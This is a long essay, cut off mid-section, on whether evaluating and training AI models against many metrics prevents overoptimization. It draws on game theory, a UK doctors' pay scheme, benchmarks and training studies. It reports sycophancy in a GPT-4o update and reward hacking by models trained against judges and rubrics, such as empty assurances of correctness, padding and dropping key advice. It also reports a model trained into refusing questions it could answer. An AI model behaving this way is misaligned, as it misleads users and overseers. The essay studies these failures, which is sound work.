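An evaluator that does not know what is missing cannot choose the right metric to add. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asks whether such an evaluator can still give developers a reason to work on the missing tasks. In the paper's setup, the evaluator cares about performance on all tasks, weighted by their importance to society, but knows only some of them. It announces how it will select tasks and score models. The developer, who may know about other tasks, then chooses the model with the highest expected score.

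If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, as HELM does, the developer optimizes for that set. Truong and colleagues prove that any incomplete set can fail. Their proof supposes that a model without the best score on the published tasks is so good at a missing one that society would be better off with it. The developer still has no incentive to choose that model. Publishing more tasks removes this possibility only if the set becomes complete. An incomplete set causes no loss, however, if the model that is best on the published tasks is also best on the rest.

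Now suppose the evaluator keeps its set of tasks secret and scores the model on one drawn at random. The developer's best response is to maximize average performance over the tasks it thinks might come up, weighted by how likely each seems. Because the developer can't tell which tasks the evaluator knows about, it may prepare for some that the evaluator doesn't.

In the example with three qualities, suppose the evaluator can test accuracy and speed but not honesty. If the developer believes that all three are equally likely to be tested, it divides its effort evenly and reaches the highest possible total, 5.48. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that honesty will be tested and a 45% chance for each of the others, honesty gets only 0.24 units of effort. Even so, the total is 4.91, compared with 4.47 when the developer knows that only accuracy and speed count.

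The benefit depends on the developer's beliefs about which tasks matter, and tasks the developer has not thought of get no deliberate effort. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most 4B times the total variation distance between the weights the developer believes the tasks deserve and the weights that reflect their true importance. This distance is the share of the total weight that would have to move between tasks to make the two match, and B is the largest difference between two models' scores on any task. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the developer misplaces 10% of the weight, the loss is at most 0.4. The loss cannot exceed B, so the bound is uninformative once the developer misplaces a quarter of the weight.

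Repeated testing also weakens the secrecy. A score based on one random task is noisy, and using k tasks reduces its variance roughly k-fold. But the developer sees the tasks after each round and learns what the evaluator tends to test. If the developer starts with correct beliefs about what matters, the bound on the loss after t rounds is 4B × kt/(kt + N), where N is the total number of tasks. With 400 tasks and four used per round, the bound is 0.36B after ten rounds and exceeds B in round 34.

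The evaluator can slow this process by using fewer tasks, which makes scores noisier, or counter it by finding and filling gaps in its task set. It can find gaps through user reports of failures and audits of which languages or types of reasoning the tests cover. In the model, such corrections make the loss shrink again over time, though how far depends on how well they fill the gaps. In practice, adding tasks can be slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

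The theory was tested in a simulation based on 48 AI systems' answers to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. A statistical analysis reduced the questions to combinations of eight underlying skills. The simulation contained 400 tasks. The evaluator knew only 90 of them, which all drew on the same four skills. The developer had a fixed capacity to divide among the eight skills.

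Performance across all 400 tasks stayed below the best possible level no matter how many tasks the evaluator published. With secret random tests, performance came close to the best possible, but only when the developer knew about tasks covering nearly all the skills and had sampled enough of them. A developer who knew about only a narrow range of tasks gained much less.

In a second simulation, with 200 rounds of testing, the loss grew steadily if the evaluator never corrected its gaps, and faster with more tasks per round. With regular corrections, the loss rose and then fell. The worst results came from using many tasks and correcting gaps slowly. Truong and colleagues point out that many benchmarks do this by default, since they publish every task and update infrequently.

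The developers in these simulations were mathematical optimizers, so the results do not show how companies would respond. Secret tests also make it harder for outsiders to check a score or hold the evaluator to account. The advice to report many metrics tends to combine two conflicting goals, informing readers and preventing overoptimization. Publishing every metric in advance helps readers understand the results, but it also shows developers which qualities they can safely neglect.

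### A payment scheme with 146 indicators

In 2004 the United Kingdom introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which linked up to a quarter of family doctors' income to their performance on 146 indicators. Seventy-six of the indicators were clinical, such as whether patients with diabetes had a recent blood pressure reading, and 70 concerned the organisation of care and patients' experience. The designers chose a wide range of indicators partly to stop doctors from concentrating on too few activities.

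*Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) examined the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. It compared 23 indicators that the scheme rewarded with 19 similar ones that it did not. The table shows how many percentage points performance was above or below the level projected from the trend before the scheme. "Measurement" means checks and record-keeping, such as testing cholesterol or noting whether a patient smokes, and "prescribing" includes vaccination.

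| Type of care | Number of indicators | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement, rewarded | 17 | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Measurement, unrewarded | 9 | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Prescribing, rewarded | 6 | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Prescribing, unrewarded | 10 | −0.9 | −1.7 |

Changes in both kinds of unrewarded care were too small to distinguish from chance in the first year, but by the third year both had fallen below their trends. The scheme rewarded flu vaccination for patients with chronic lung disease but not for those with congestive heart disease, which allows a useful comparison of the same activity with and without a reward. In the third year, vaccination was 10.4 points above trend for the lung patients and 5.2 points below trend for the heart patients.

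Most unrewarded care still improved, though more slowly, rather than collapsing as the simplest theory would predict. For example, the share of patients with high blood pressure who had a blood glucose result on record rose from 46% in 2002–3 to 78% in 2006–7, but the earlier trend would have taken it to 91%. Doctors had professional reasons to provide good care without a bonus, and other quality improvement programmes were under way. The payments also had a ceiling, which most practices reached on most of the rewarded indicators in the first year. Doran and colleagues suggest that the wide range of indicators may have limited the harm to unrewarded care, which would support the advice to use many metrics. They could not test this because there was no comparable scheme with fewer indicators.

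The government introduced the scheme everywhere at once, so there was no control group. Some of the shortfall may have arisen because improvement would have slowed anyway as performance approached 100%. Some of the gains may also have come from better record-keeping. Five of the six largest increases among the rewarded indicators were for recording whether patients smoked, and some doctors may already have been asking without writing down the answer.

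*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), a later review, covers 30 studies. Across the rewarded indicators, the median gain over the earlier trend was 6.1 points after one year but only 0.7 after three. The median unrewarded indicator was 1.9 points below trend after three years. This last figure comes from the same 19 indicators that Doran and colleagues studied, so it does not independently confirm their finding.

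The review also covers indicators that the scheme stopped rewarding. Three years after the payments ended, the median result for 31 such indicators was 12.8 points lower than expected. These results are easier to interpret because performance had been stable beforehand, although doctors may have stopped recording some care they still provided. For seven complex tasks, such as examining the feet of patients with diabetes, the median drop was 46.1 points.

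Some studies in the review found benefits outside the scheme. For example, rewarding doctors for advising one group of patients on quitting smoking was associated with more such advice for other groups. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts such benefits when work on one task makes another easier. But patients reported slightly worse continuity of care, and Ho and colleagues describe signs of gaming. Blood pressure readings that counted toward payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of the year and tended to fall right at the target.

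The scheme could also leave out patients within the activities it rewarded. Under a rule called exception reporting, doctors could exclude patients for whom a target was inappropriate, such as those who were terminally ill or could not safely take a drug. An earlier study by Doran and other colleagues found that the median practice excluded 6% of patients in the first year, and 1% of practices excluded more than 15%. The exclusion rate was the strongest predictor of a practice's reported achievement. In 2005–6, exclusions averaged 3% for measurement and 13% for treatment.

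These figures do not prove that doctors gamed the targets. Doctors would be expected to exclude more patients from treatment targets than from measurement targets, because a drug may be unsuitable for a patient whose blood pressure is still easy to check. *Exception Reporting Improves Pay-for-Performance Benefits* (2008), a report in Contemporary Pediatrics, describes a later study which concluded that doctors rarely excluded patients to hide missed targets. Without the rule allowing exclusions, doctors would have had a financial reason to push unsuitable treatment on patients.

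Still, older patients, poorer patients and those with several illnesses were slightly more likely to be excluded from practices' scores, according to *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities* (2025), a review of earlier reviews. Excluded patients were also more likely to die in the following year, perhaps because doctors reasonably excluded many of the sickest. Even so, a practice's score contained no information about how well it had treated the patients it excluded, and adding more indicators with the same exclusion rule would not have changed that.

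### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI decided within three days that this behaviour was unacceptable and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

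OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update before releasing it. Automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests mostly examined harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. A small group of users tried the new model in A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on real users, and the results suggested that they liked it. The automated evaluations also "generally looked good", though OpenAI does not give the scores.

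None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically tracked sycophancy, although the company's published principles for model behaviour discouraged it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process.

The A/B tests were also a weaker check than they seemed. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it lists the same kind of ratings among the measures it uses in A/B tests. If people sometimes rate agreeable answers higher, training can make the model more agreeable, and that change can then show up as an improvement in the test. The ratings are therefore not a held-out metric, even though the test uses new conversations.

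The extra training reward may have made matters worse. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The same can happen in the example of accuracy, speed and honesty. With one metric for accuracy and one for speed, the true total is 4.47. Adding a second accuracy metric with equal weight shifts the developer's effort to eight units on accuracy and two on speed, and the true total falls to 4.24 because the new metric duplicates one the developer already had.

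The only warning before release came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable metrics over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. This is the company's own account, written within days of withdrawing the update, and it does not separate how much each change in the update contributed to the sycophancy.

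OpenAI said it would add evaluations for sycophancy to its release process and consider an additional trial phase with volunteers. It also committed to blocking a release if qualitative evidence points to problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good. The new evaluations address a problem the company has already identified, while the commitment could also help with problems it has no metric for yet.

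## What happens when a model is trained against many criteria?

In training experiments, researchers can separate effects that they could not separate using OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update. They train a model against one set of scores, then measure the result with an answer key or a held-out judge. If using many metrics prevents overoptimization, the held-out score should keep rising along with the training score.

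Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimized language models against a single score. The score came from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. When they optimized a language model against one of the smaller models, its gold score rose at first and later fell, even as its score from the smaller model kept rising.

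One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. There the gold score followed a simple formula:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, α is the initial benefit, and β is the damage. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If normally distributed noise were the only problem, the gold score would never have fallen, so the experiment involved more than the regressional form of Goodhart's law. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers later found a similar rise and fall in training methods that use no separate reward model.

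### Several reward models instead of one

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with five reward models at a time. The models learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which determined some starting parameters and the order of the data. They compared three ways of combining the models' scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean.

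Suppose five reward models score two answers. The first answer gets 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and the second gets 1.8 from every model. The first has the higher mean, 2 to 1.8, because of one outlying score. Using the lowest score instead puts the second answer ahead, 1.8 to 1, and so does subtracting half the variance from the mean, 1.8 to 0. But if all five reward models wrongly give the first answer a 6, it ranks first under all three methods.

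In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. The gain reached about 75% when the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the training pairs to imitate disagreement among human raters. With these noisy labels, averaging the reward models' scores still led to overoptimization, but the two more cautious methods did not.

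Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The cautious methods reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using real human preferences. They suspected that reward models built on the same base model would share its mistakes, so they trained five base models from scratch and made five reward models from each. They tested these on summarizing online posts, with a larger reward model as the judge. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the unoptimized model's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that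 shared a base model and 90% for ensembles with five different base models.

Even the more diverse ensembles rewarded some bad habits. When the researchers trained an assistant for helpfulness, about half of its answers became lists, compared with only about 8% of the answers in the human preference data. When they trained a summarization model for quality, its summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and led the model to leave out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims contains fewer errors.

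All the reward models in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so a penalty for disagreement could not prevent them, as Afrin and Shihab's analysis predicts. Eisenstein and colleagues give a reason to expect shared errors during training in particular. As training moves the outputs away from the preference data, the reward models have to extrapolate, and they may all err in the same direction.

### Panels of different language models

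These ensembles consisted of closely related models, all trained on the same preferences. A panel of unrelated language models might be harder to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. A small Qwen model wrote solutions, and the reward was the log probability that a judge would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model judged its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching training on the true answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct.

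Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four judges from different developers: the Qwen model itself, Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral-Nemo. The reward became smoother, but the same late collapse followed. The model had found templates that most of the judges accepted even when the solution was wrong.

Accuracy did remain stable when the researchers showed the judge the correct answer for 10% of the problems, and it declined only slightly with 1%. They used a single judge for this, so a few correct answers protected training better than three additional judges did.

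Requiring every judge to approve is a stricter rule than averaging. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), three judges separately accepted 26%, 45% and 60% of a model's incorrect programs. Only 16% of the incorrect programs passed all three, but the figure would have been about 7% if the judges' mistakes had been independent. Two of the three judges were Qwen models, including the one that had written the programs.

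Shared errors can also damage one category of answers without affecting the usual scores. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and an abstention 0.5. The 750 training questions for a Llama model included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The model had answered all twelve correctly, but a strict judge rejected eleven of the answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 other former capitals it had previously named correctly. When the researchers blocked the phrase "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it had not forgotten them.

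A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers and still eliminated 85% to 95% of the category. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal this loss because the judges had concentrated the refusals in particular categories. Out of every 100 new questions, models trained with the strict judges refused 25.5 that they could have answered, compared with 26.6 for models trained with equally frequent random rejections.

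*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends that developers test a panel of judges by checking whether a trick that works on one judge also works on the others, and measuring quality on the task itself.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning uses one judge to score each response on many criteria, whereas the panels above used several judges to answer the same question. Developers use it for tasks that have no answer key, such as medical advice.

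For each prompt, a person or a language model writes a rubric, which is a list of K criteria with a weight for each. The model in training then writes several answers to the prompt. For each answer, a judge model decides whether each criterion holds, giving s = 1 if it does and s = 0 if it does not. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer satisfies:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

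The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt, then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. It repeats this with new prompts. Rubrics often contain 20 to 30 criteria, so this is a nearly pure test of training on many metrics.

### Is the judge at fault, or are the criteria?

A model can get an undeserved reward because the judge credits a criterion that the answer does not meet, or because the answer meets the criteria and is still bad. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science rubrics, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as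 a held-out panel. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of each.

Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the training judge's errors as the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not increase.

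The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. In about 36% of the errors, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as giving one item when two were required. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied or left out. In the rest, the judge accepted a loose match, such as an answer on the right topic that did not make the required point.

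To test the criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model with the one trained by the strong judge, first with the medical rubrics and then without them. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without them. Because the same judges reversed their preference, errors in applying the criteria cannot be the main explanation.

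After training, the model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was on things an answer should contain and only 8.6% was on being correct or avoiding something. Listing facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. The trained model met 42.5% of the criteria for what to contain, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of those for being correct or avoiding something, down from 51.6%.

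A stronger judge still reduced the decline in overall quality. In medicine, the decline was less than half as large as with the weak judge, and in science it shrank from 1.65 points to 0.31. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge about as much as the 7-billion-parameter model did. However, the team ran each configuration only once and did not change the rubrics to see whether the missing criteria caused the decline.

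### How easy criteria pay for serious omissions

Another possible cause is the weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this by keeping the criteria fixed and changing how they are combined. The table adapts one of the paper's medical rubrics, for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The first and fourth criteria are invented and simplified.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
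|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the patient to urgent in-person care | 10 | yes | no |
| Lists urgent warning signs | 10 | yes | yes |
| Notes that the pain followed an accident | 8 | yes | yes |
| Explains what a doctor may check | 9 | no | yes |
| Mentions whiplash or muscle strain | 7 | no | yes |
| Weighted sum | 44 | 28 (64%) | 34 (77%) |

If a model starts out writing Answer A and learns to write Answer B, its reward rises by 14 percentage points even though it drops the most important advice. The explanations are easy to add, and they gain more reward than the omission loses. Suppose instead that the first three criteria form one group and the last two another, and that an answer gets a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. Answer A still gets 28 points, but Answer B gets only 16, so Answer A now scores higher.

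The experiment trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on rubrics like this one, then tested them on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. "Coverage" is the score on criteria specific to each case, which resemble those used in training. "Appropriateness" is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. The results below are averages over three training runs of the smaller model.

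| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold jointly | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

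Training on the weighted sum improved coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. The answers became about four times as long. For a prompt stating only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Length alone does not explain the drop in appropriateness, since answers 42% shorter scored almost as badly. Giving the critical criteria more weight did not help either.

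Combining the same criteria differently recovered roughly a third of the loss and improved coverage. Giving partial credit for each rewritten group worked about as well as strict all-or-nothing scoring, and so did asking the judge for one overall score after reading the whole list. None of these methods gives a fixed reward for meeting a single criterion by itself.

The problem was visible before training. When the researchers edited the original model's answers, naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase. Grouping the criteria removed the reward for naming items, but deleting the key recommendation still lowered the score by only 0.8 points with the grouped criteria and 2.2 with the rewritten groups. Joint scoring therefore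 did more to stop rewarding padding than to penalize the omission.

Joint scoring also adds the groups' scores together. In the full version of the car accident rubric, the emergency group has 59 of the 233 points, so an answer that fails this group and passes the other three still receives 75% of the reward. This may be one reason appropriateness stayed far below the original model's 54.1 under every form of joint scoring. The original model scored high partly because its cautious answers left out much of what the cases required, so the comparison involves a trade-off between appropriateness and coverage, and the higher score alone does not make the original model better.

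The effect depends on the subject. On a different test, with four general criteria for appropriateness, training on a weighted sum lowered the score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria barely helped, and only rewriting them recovered most of the loss. Many science criteria required a derivation, so the model earned nothing for just naming a term, but it could still earn reward by adding correct material that nobody had asked for.

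Less intense optimization also helped. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness to 49.3, although coverage fell back to 28.4. A model trained to imitate example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, did better on both measures, reaching 66.3 for appropriateness and about 35 for coverage. Choosing the best of six answers is much weaker optimization than hundreds of training steps, but the quality of the examples may account for much of the difference. The imitation-trained model also lost up to 12 points on a science test outside its main subject.

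### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but removes a random 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria at each training step. It scores all answers to the prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A model can therefore no longer rely on the same trick being rewarded at every step.

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained without dropout was scored on hard medical questions by a held-out Claude judge. Its score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. In science, the held-out score peaked at 67.5% and then fell by more than 21 points, by which time every answer reached the maximum length.

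Dropping half the criteria raised the average held-out score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. This slowed the decline, but the science score still fell by 16.4 points after its peak. Smaller models gained less, and less consistently. With 60% of the criteria dropped, the medical score was slightly worse than without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer.

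Yang and colleagues' mathematics shows why the benefit is limited. Randomly dropping a share f of the criteria multiplies an answer's expected lead over its rivals by 1 − f, but the algorithm's normalization cancels that factor, so dropout changes only the noise. Suppose one answer leads its rivals by 12 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 2 points on each of six. With f = 0.5, both have an expected lead of 6, but the standard deviation is 6 for the first and 2.4 for the second. Training therefore rewards broad improvements more reliably than narrow ones.

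This should make tricks that satisfy a single criterion less rewarding. But the noise would also affect an answer whose only advantage was sending the patient to hospital. In the experiment, at least, results improved on the more demanding criteria. The share of medical criteria about adapting to context that were satisfied rose from 31.3% to 44.0%.

Duplicate criteria weaken the method for the same reason that correlated metrics provide fewer independent checks than their number suggests. If three criteria express one requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues found that grouping similar criteria and dropping them together improved held-out scores further. Concentrating the reward on the criteria that best distinguished the answers produced lower held-out scores than leaving the rubric unchanged.

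The method resembles the secret random tests that might encourage developers to work on a broader range of tasks. But it draws only from criteria in the rubric, so it doesn't reward qualities the rubric omits.

Stopping earlier would have helped more than dropout. Without dropout, the science model peaked at 67.5%, ten points above its average late in training with dropout. But the training judge's score didn't show when to stop, and the held-out judge cost about 20 times as much per word of text. The held-out judge would also no longer be held out if it were used to choose the stopping point. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, based on how much a model's answers change when it is given the rubric. In their runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the held-out score's peak.

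### Adding what the rubric leaves out

If missing criteria cause the problem, developers could add them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this by adding one criterion to every rubric: whether the answer addressed the question, stayed within its scope and suited the person asking. With a weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping the existing criteria did. With the rewritten groups, it raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. Coverage did not fall in either case.

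One well-chosen metric improved the result about as much as a better way of combining some 30 others, and the two improvements worked together. But the new metric measured nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria used to evaluate the result, so the test shows only that developers can fix an omission they know about.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find omissions in a rubric before training. One language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, and another revises the rubric to catch the defect. For instance, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to one that also places Paris in Asia. After up to seven rounds of attack and repair, the revised rubrics gave the best training results in 13 of 15 comparisons with rubrics written in other ways. The process depends on a judge recognizing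 that the answer is bad, so the revised rubric will still miss any defect the judge overlooks.

### How far can held-out judges be trusted?

Most of these conclusions depend on another model's judgment. This was harmless in Gao and colleagues' experiment, because they defined the gold model's score as the truth, but it matters more in medicine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared its main judge's ratings of HealthBench answers with physicians' ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement of the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with individual physicians was close to physicians' agreement with one another (0.62 versus 0.65), but neither was high. For complex answers, the figures were 0.45 and 0.57.

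Bias in the held-out judge could explain the results only if the bias changed during training. A judge that always scores answers 5 points too low shifts the whole curve down but does not make a rising curve fall. If a judge penalizes long answers more than doctors do, though, its scores will decline as the answers get longer, even if the advice remains just as good.

Judges related to the training judge tend to underestimate the damage. Appropriateness fell by 28.1 points with DeepSeek as the judge, but by only 8.2 with a judge from the same model family as the training judge. Similarly, Eisenstein and colleagues detected more overoptimization with a language model not trained on the preference data than with an evaluator trained on it. A developer who checks results with a judge closely related to the training judge may therefore wrongly conclude that using many criteria prevented overoptimization.

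Unrelated judges can also contradict each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models compare science answers without a rubric. In the cases where each judge had a consistent preference, DeepSeek preferred the original model 1% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 90%. Both preferred the original medical model to the one trained on a weighted sum, but they disagreed about whether the rewritten groups had made the medical model better or worse than the original. The evidence for the ranking of training methods is stronger than the evidence that the best method improved the model overall.

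The strongest evidence comes from tasks with known answers, where showing the effect does not require trusting a held-out judge. Rentschler and Roberts found that accuracy on school mathematics fell while four judges' average score rose, and Yue and Vance could check the refused capitals against an answer key. Both studies used small models and simple questions, so they leave open how large the effect would be in a leading commercial model.

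## Do broad benchmark suites resist gaming?

In the training experiments, judges' scores changed the model directly. Public benchmarks usually affect models less directly, because developers choose training data and methods with an eye to the benchmarks they know customers and rivals will look at. A broad suite should be harder to game, because a developer would have to raise scores on many tasks at once.

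Stanford University's HELM is the fullest statement of the case for many metrics. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 16 core scenarios, such as summarizing English news articles. They used seven kinds of metric:

- accuracy
- calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right
- robustness, or accuracy when the input contains typos and similar changes
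- fairness, or accuracy when, for example, the dialect changes
- bias in the text the model writes
- toxicity of that text
- efficiency

They measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of scenario and metric. Another 26 scenarios covered particular skills and risks, such as reasoning and disinformation.

Most earlier benchmarks reported accuracy and left other concerns to separate datasets. With HELM, Liang and colleagues aimed to measure every metric on the same scenarios, so that readers could see trade-offs and would not treat metrics other than accuracy as secondary. Their stated reasons concern coverage and comparison more than gaming. Before HELM, researchers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had no test in common. HELM raised the figure to 96%. Stanford ran the tests itself, with the same prompts for every model, which removed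 one opportunity for gaming because developers could no longer choose which of these results appeared. This protection came from having an outside evaluator, so it would work as well with one metric as with seven.

The side-by-side results exposed problems that accuracy alone would have missed. On a test of questions about stories, the third most accurate model fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the researchers introduced typos and similar changes. More accurate models tended to be worse calibrated on one commonsense test but better calibrated on a science test. On BBQ, a test of social bias, only the three most accurate models leaned toward common stereotypes when answering ambiguous questions.

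In HELM, accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across all scenarios. This is partly because the robustness and fairness metrics are the worst accuracy over altered versions of the same questions. Any error in the answer key therefore affects all three.

HELM ranked models by mean win rate, which is how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen scenario. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) explains that HELM's scenarios used metrics with different scales, which made a plain average hard to interpret. A successor, HELM Capabilities, switched to the mean score in 2025. Its five benchmarks test general knowledge, graduate-level science, instruction following, conversation and mathematics, and Stanford put its safety tests on a separate leaderboard. Stanford therefore still measures more than accuracy, but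 its main capability ranking no longer follows HELM's original idea of showing calibration, robustness and fairness for the same scenarios.

### How much does each benchmark add?

Psychologists use factor analysis to test whether a few underlying abilities explain people's results on many tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies the method to AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each task as a test item. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, a single number for each model, called a general factor, can account for much of the variation in their scores.

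Recent estimates of how much of the variance in benchmark scores a single factor explains range from about two thirds to nine tenths. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, and it cites an earlier estimate of 66% from 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the figure at 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70%, but two more were larger than would be expected from random data. An early analysis of 29 models on HELM also found several factors, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that those for comprehension and reasoning had a correlation of 0.51.

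These percentages depend heavily on which models are in the sample. A sample ranging from very small to very large models will show a strong general factor, because large models do better at almost everything. In the HELM analysis, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Buyers mostly compare a few leading models of similar ability, whose rankings can differ much more between benchmarks. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that rankings varied substantially even across the subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 fields.

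The general factor may mean that most benchmarks are redundant. If nine of them already place a model accurately, a tenth that follows the same pattern adds little. Some safety benchmarks also track general ability. But these correlations are between scores, not errors, so they cannot be used in the formula for the effective number of metrics. Like agreement among judges, they could mean either that the benchmarks are all accurate or that they share a flaw, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

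The other reading is that a regular pattern makes exceptions easier to notice. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a bifactor model, which splits each result into a general part and a part specific to one benchmark:

result = a × general ability + b × benchmark-specific ability + noise

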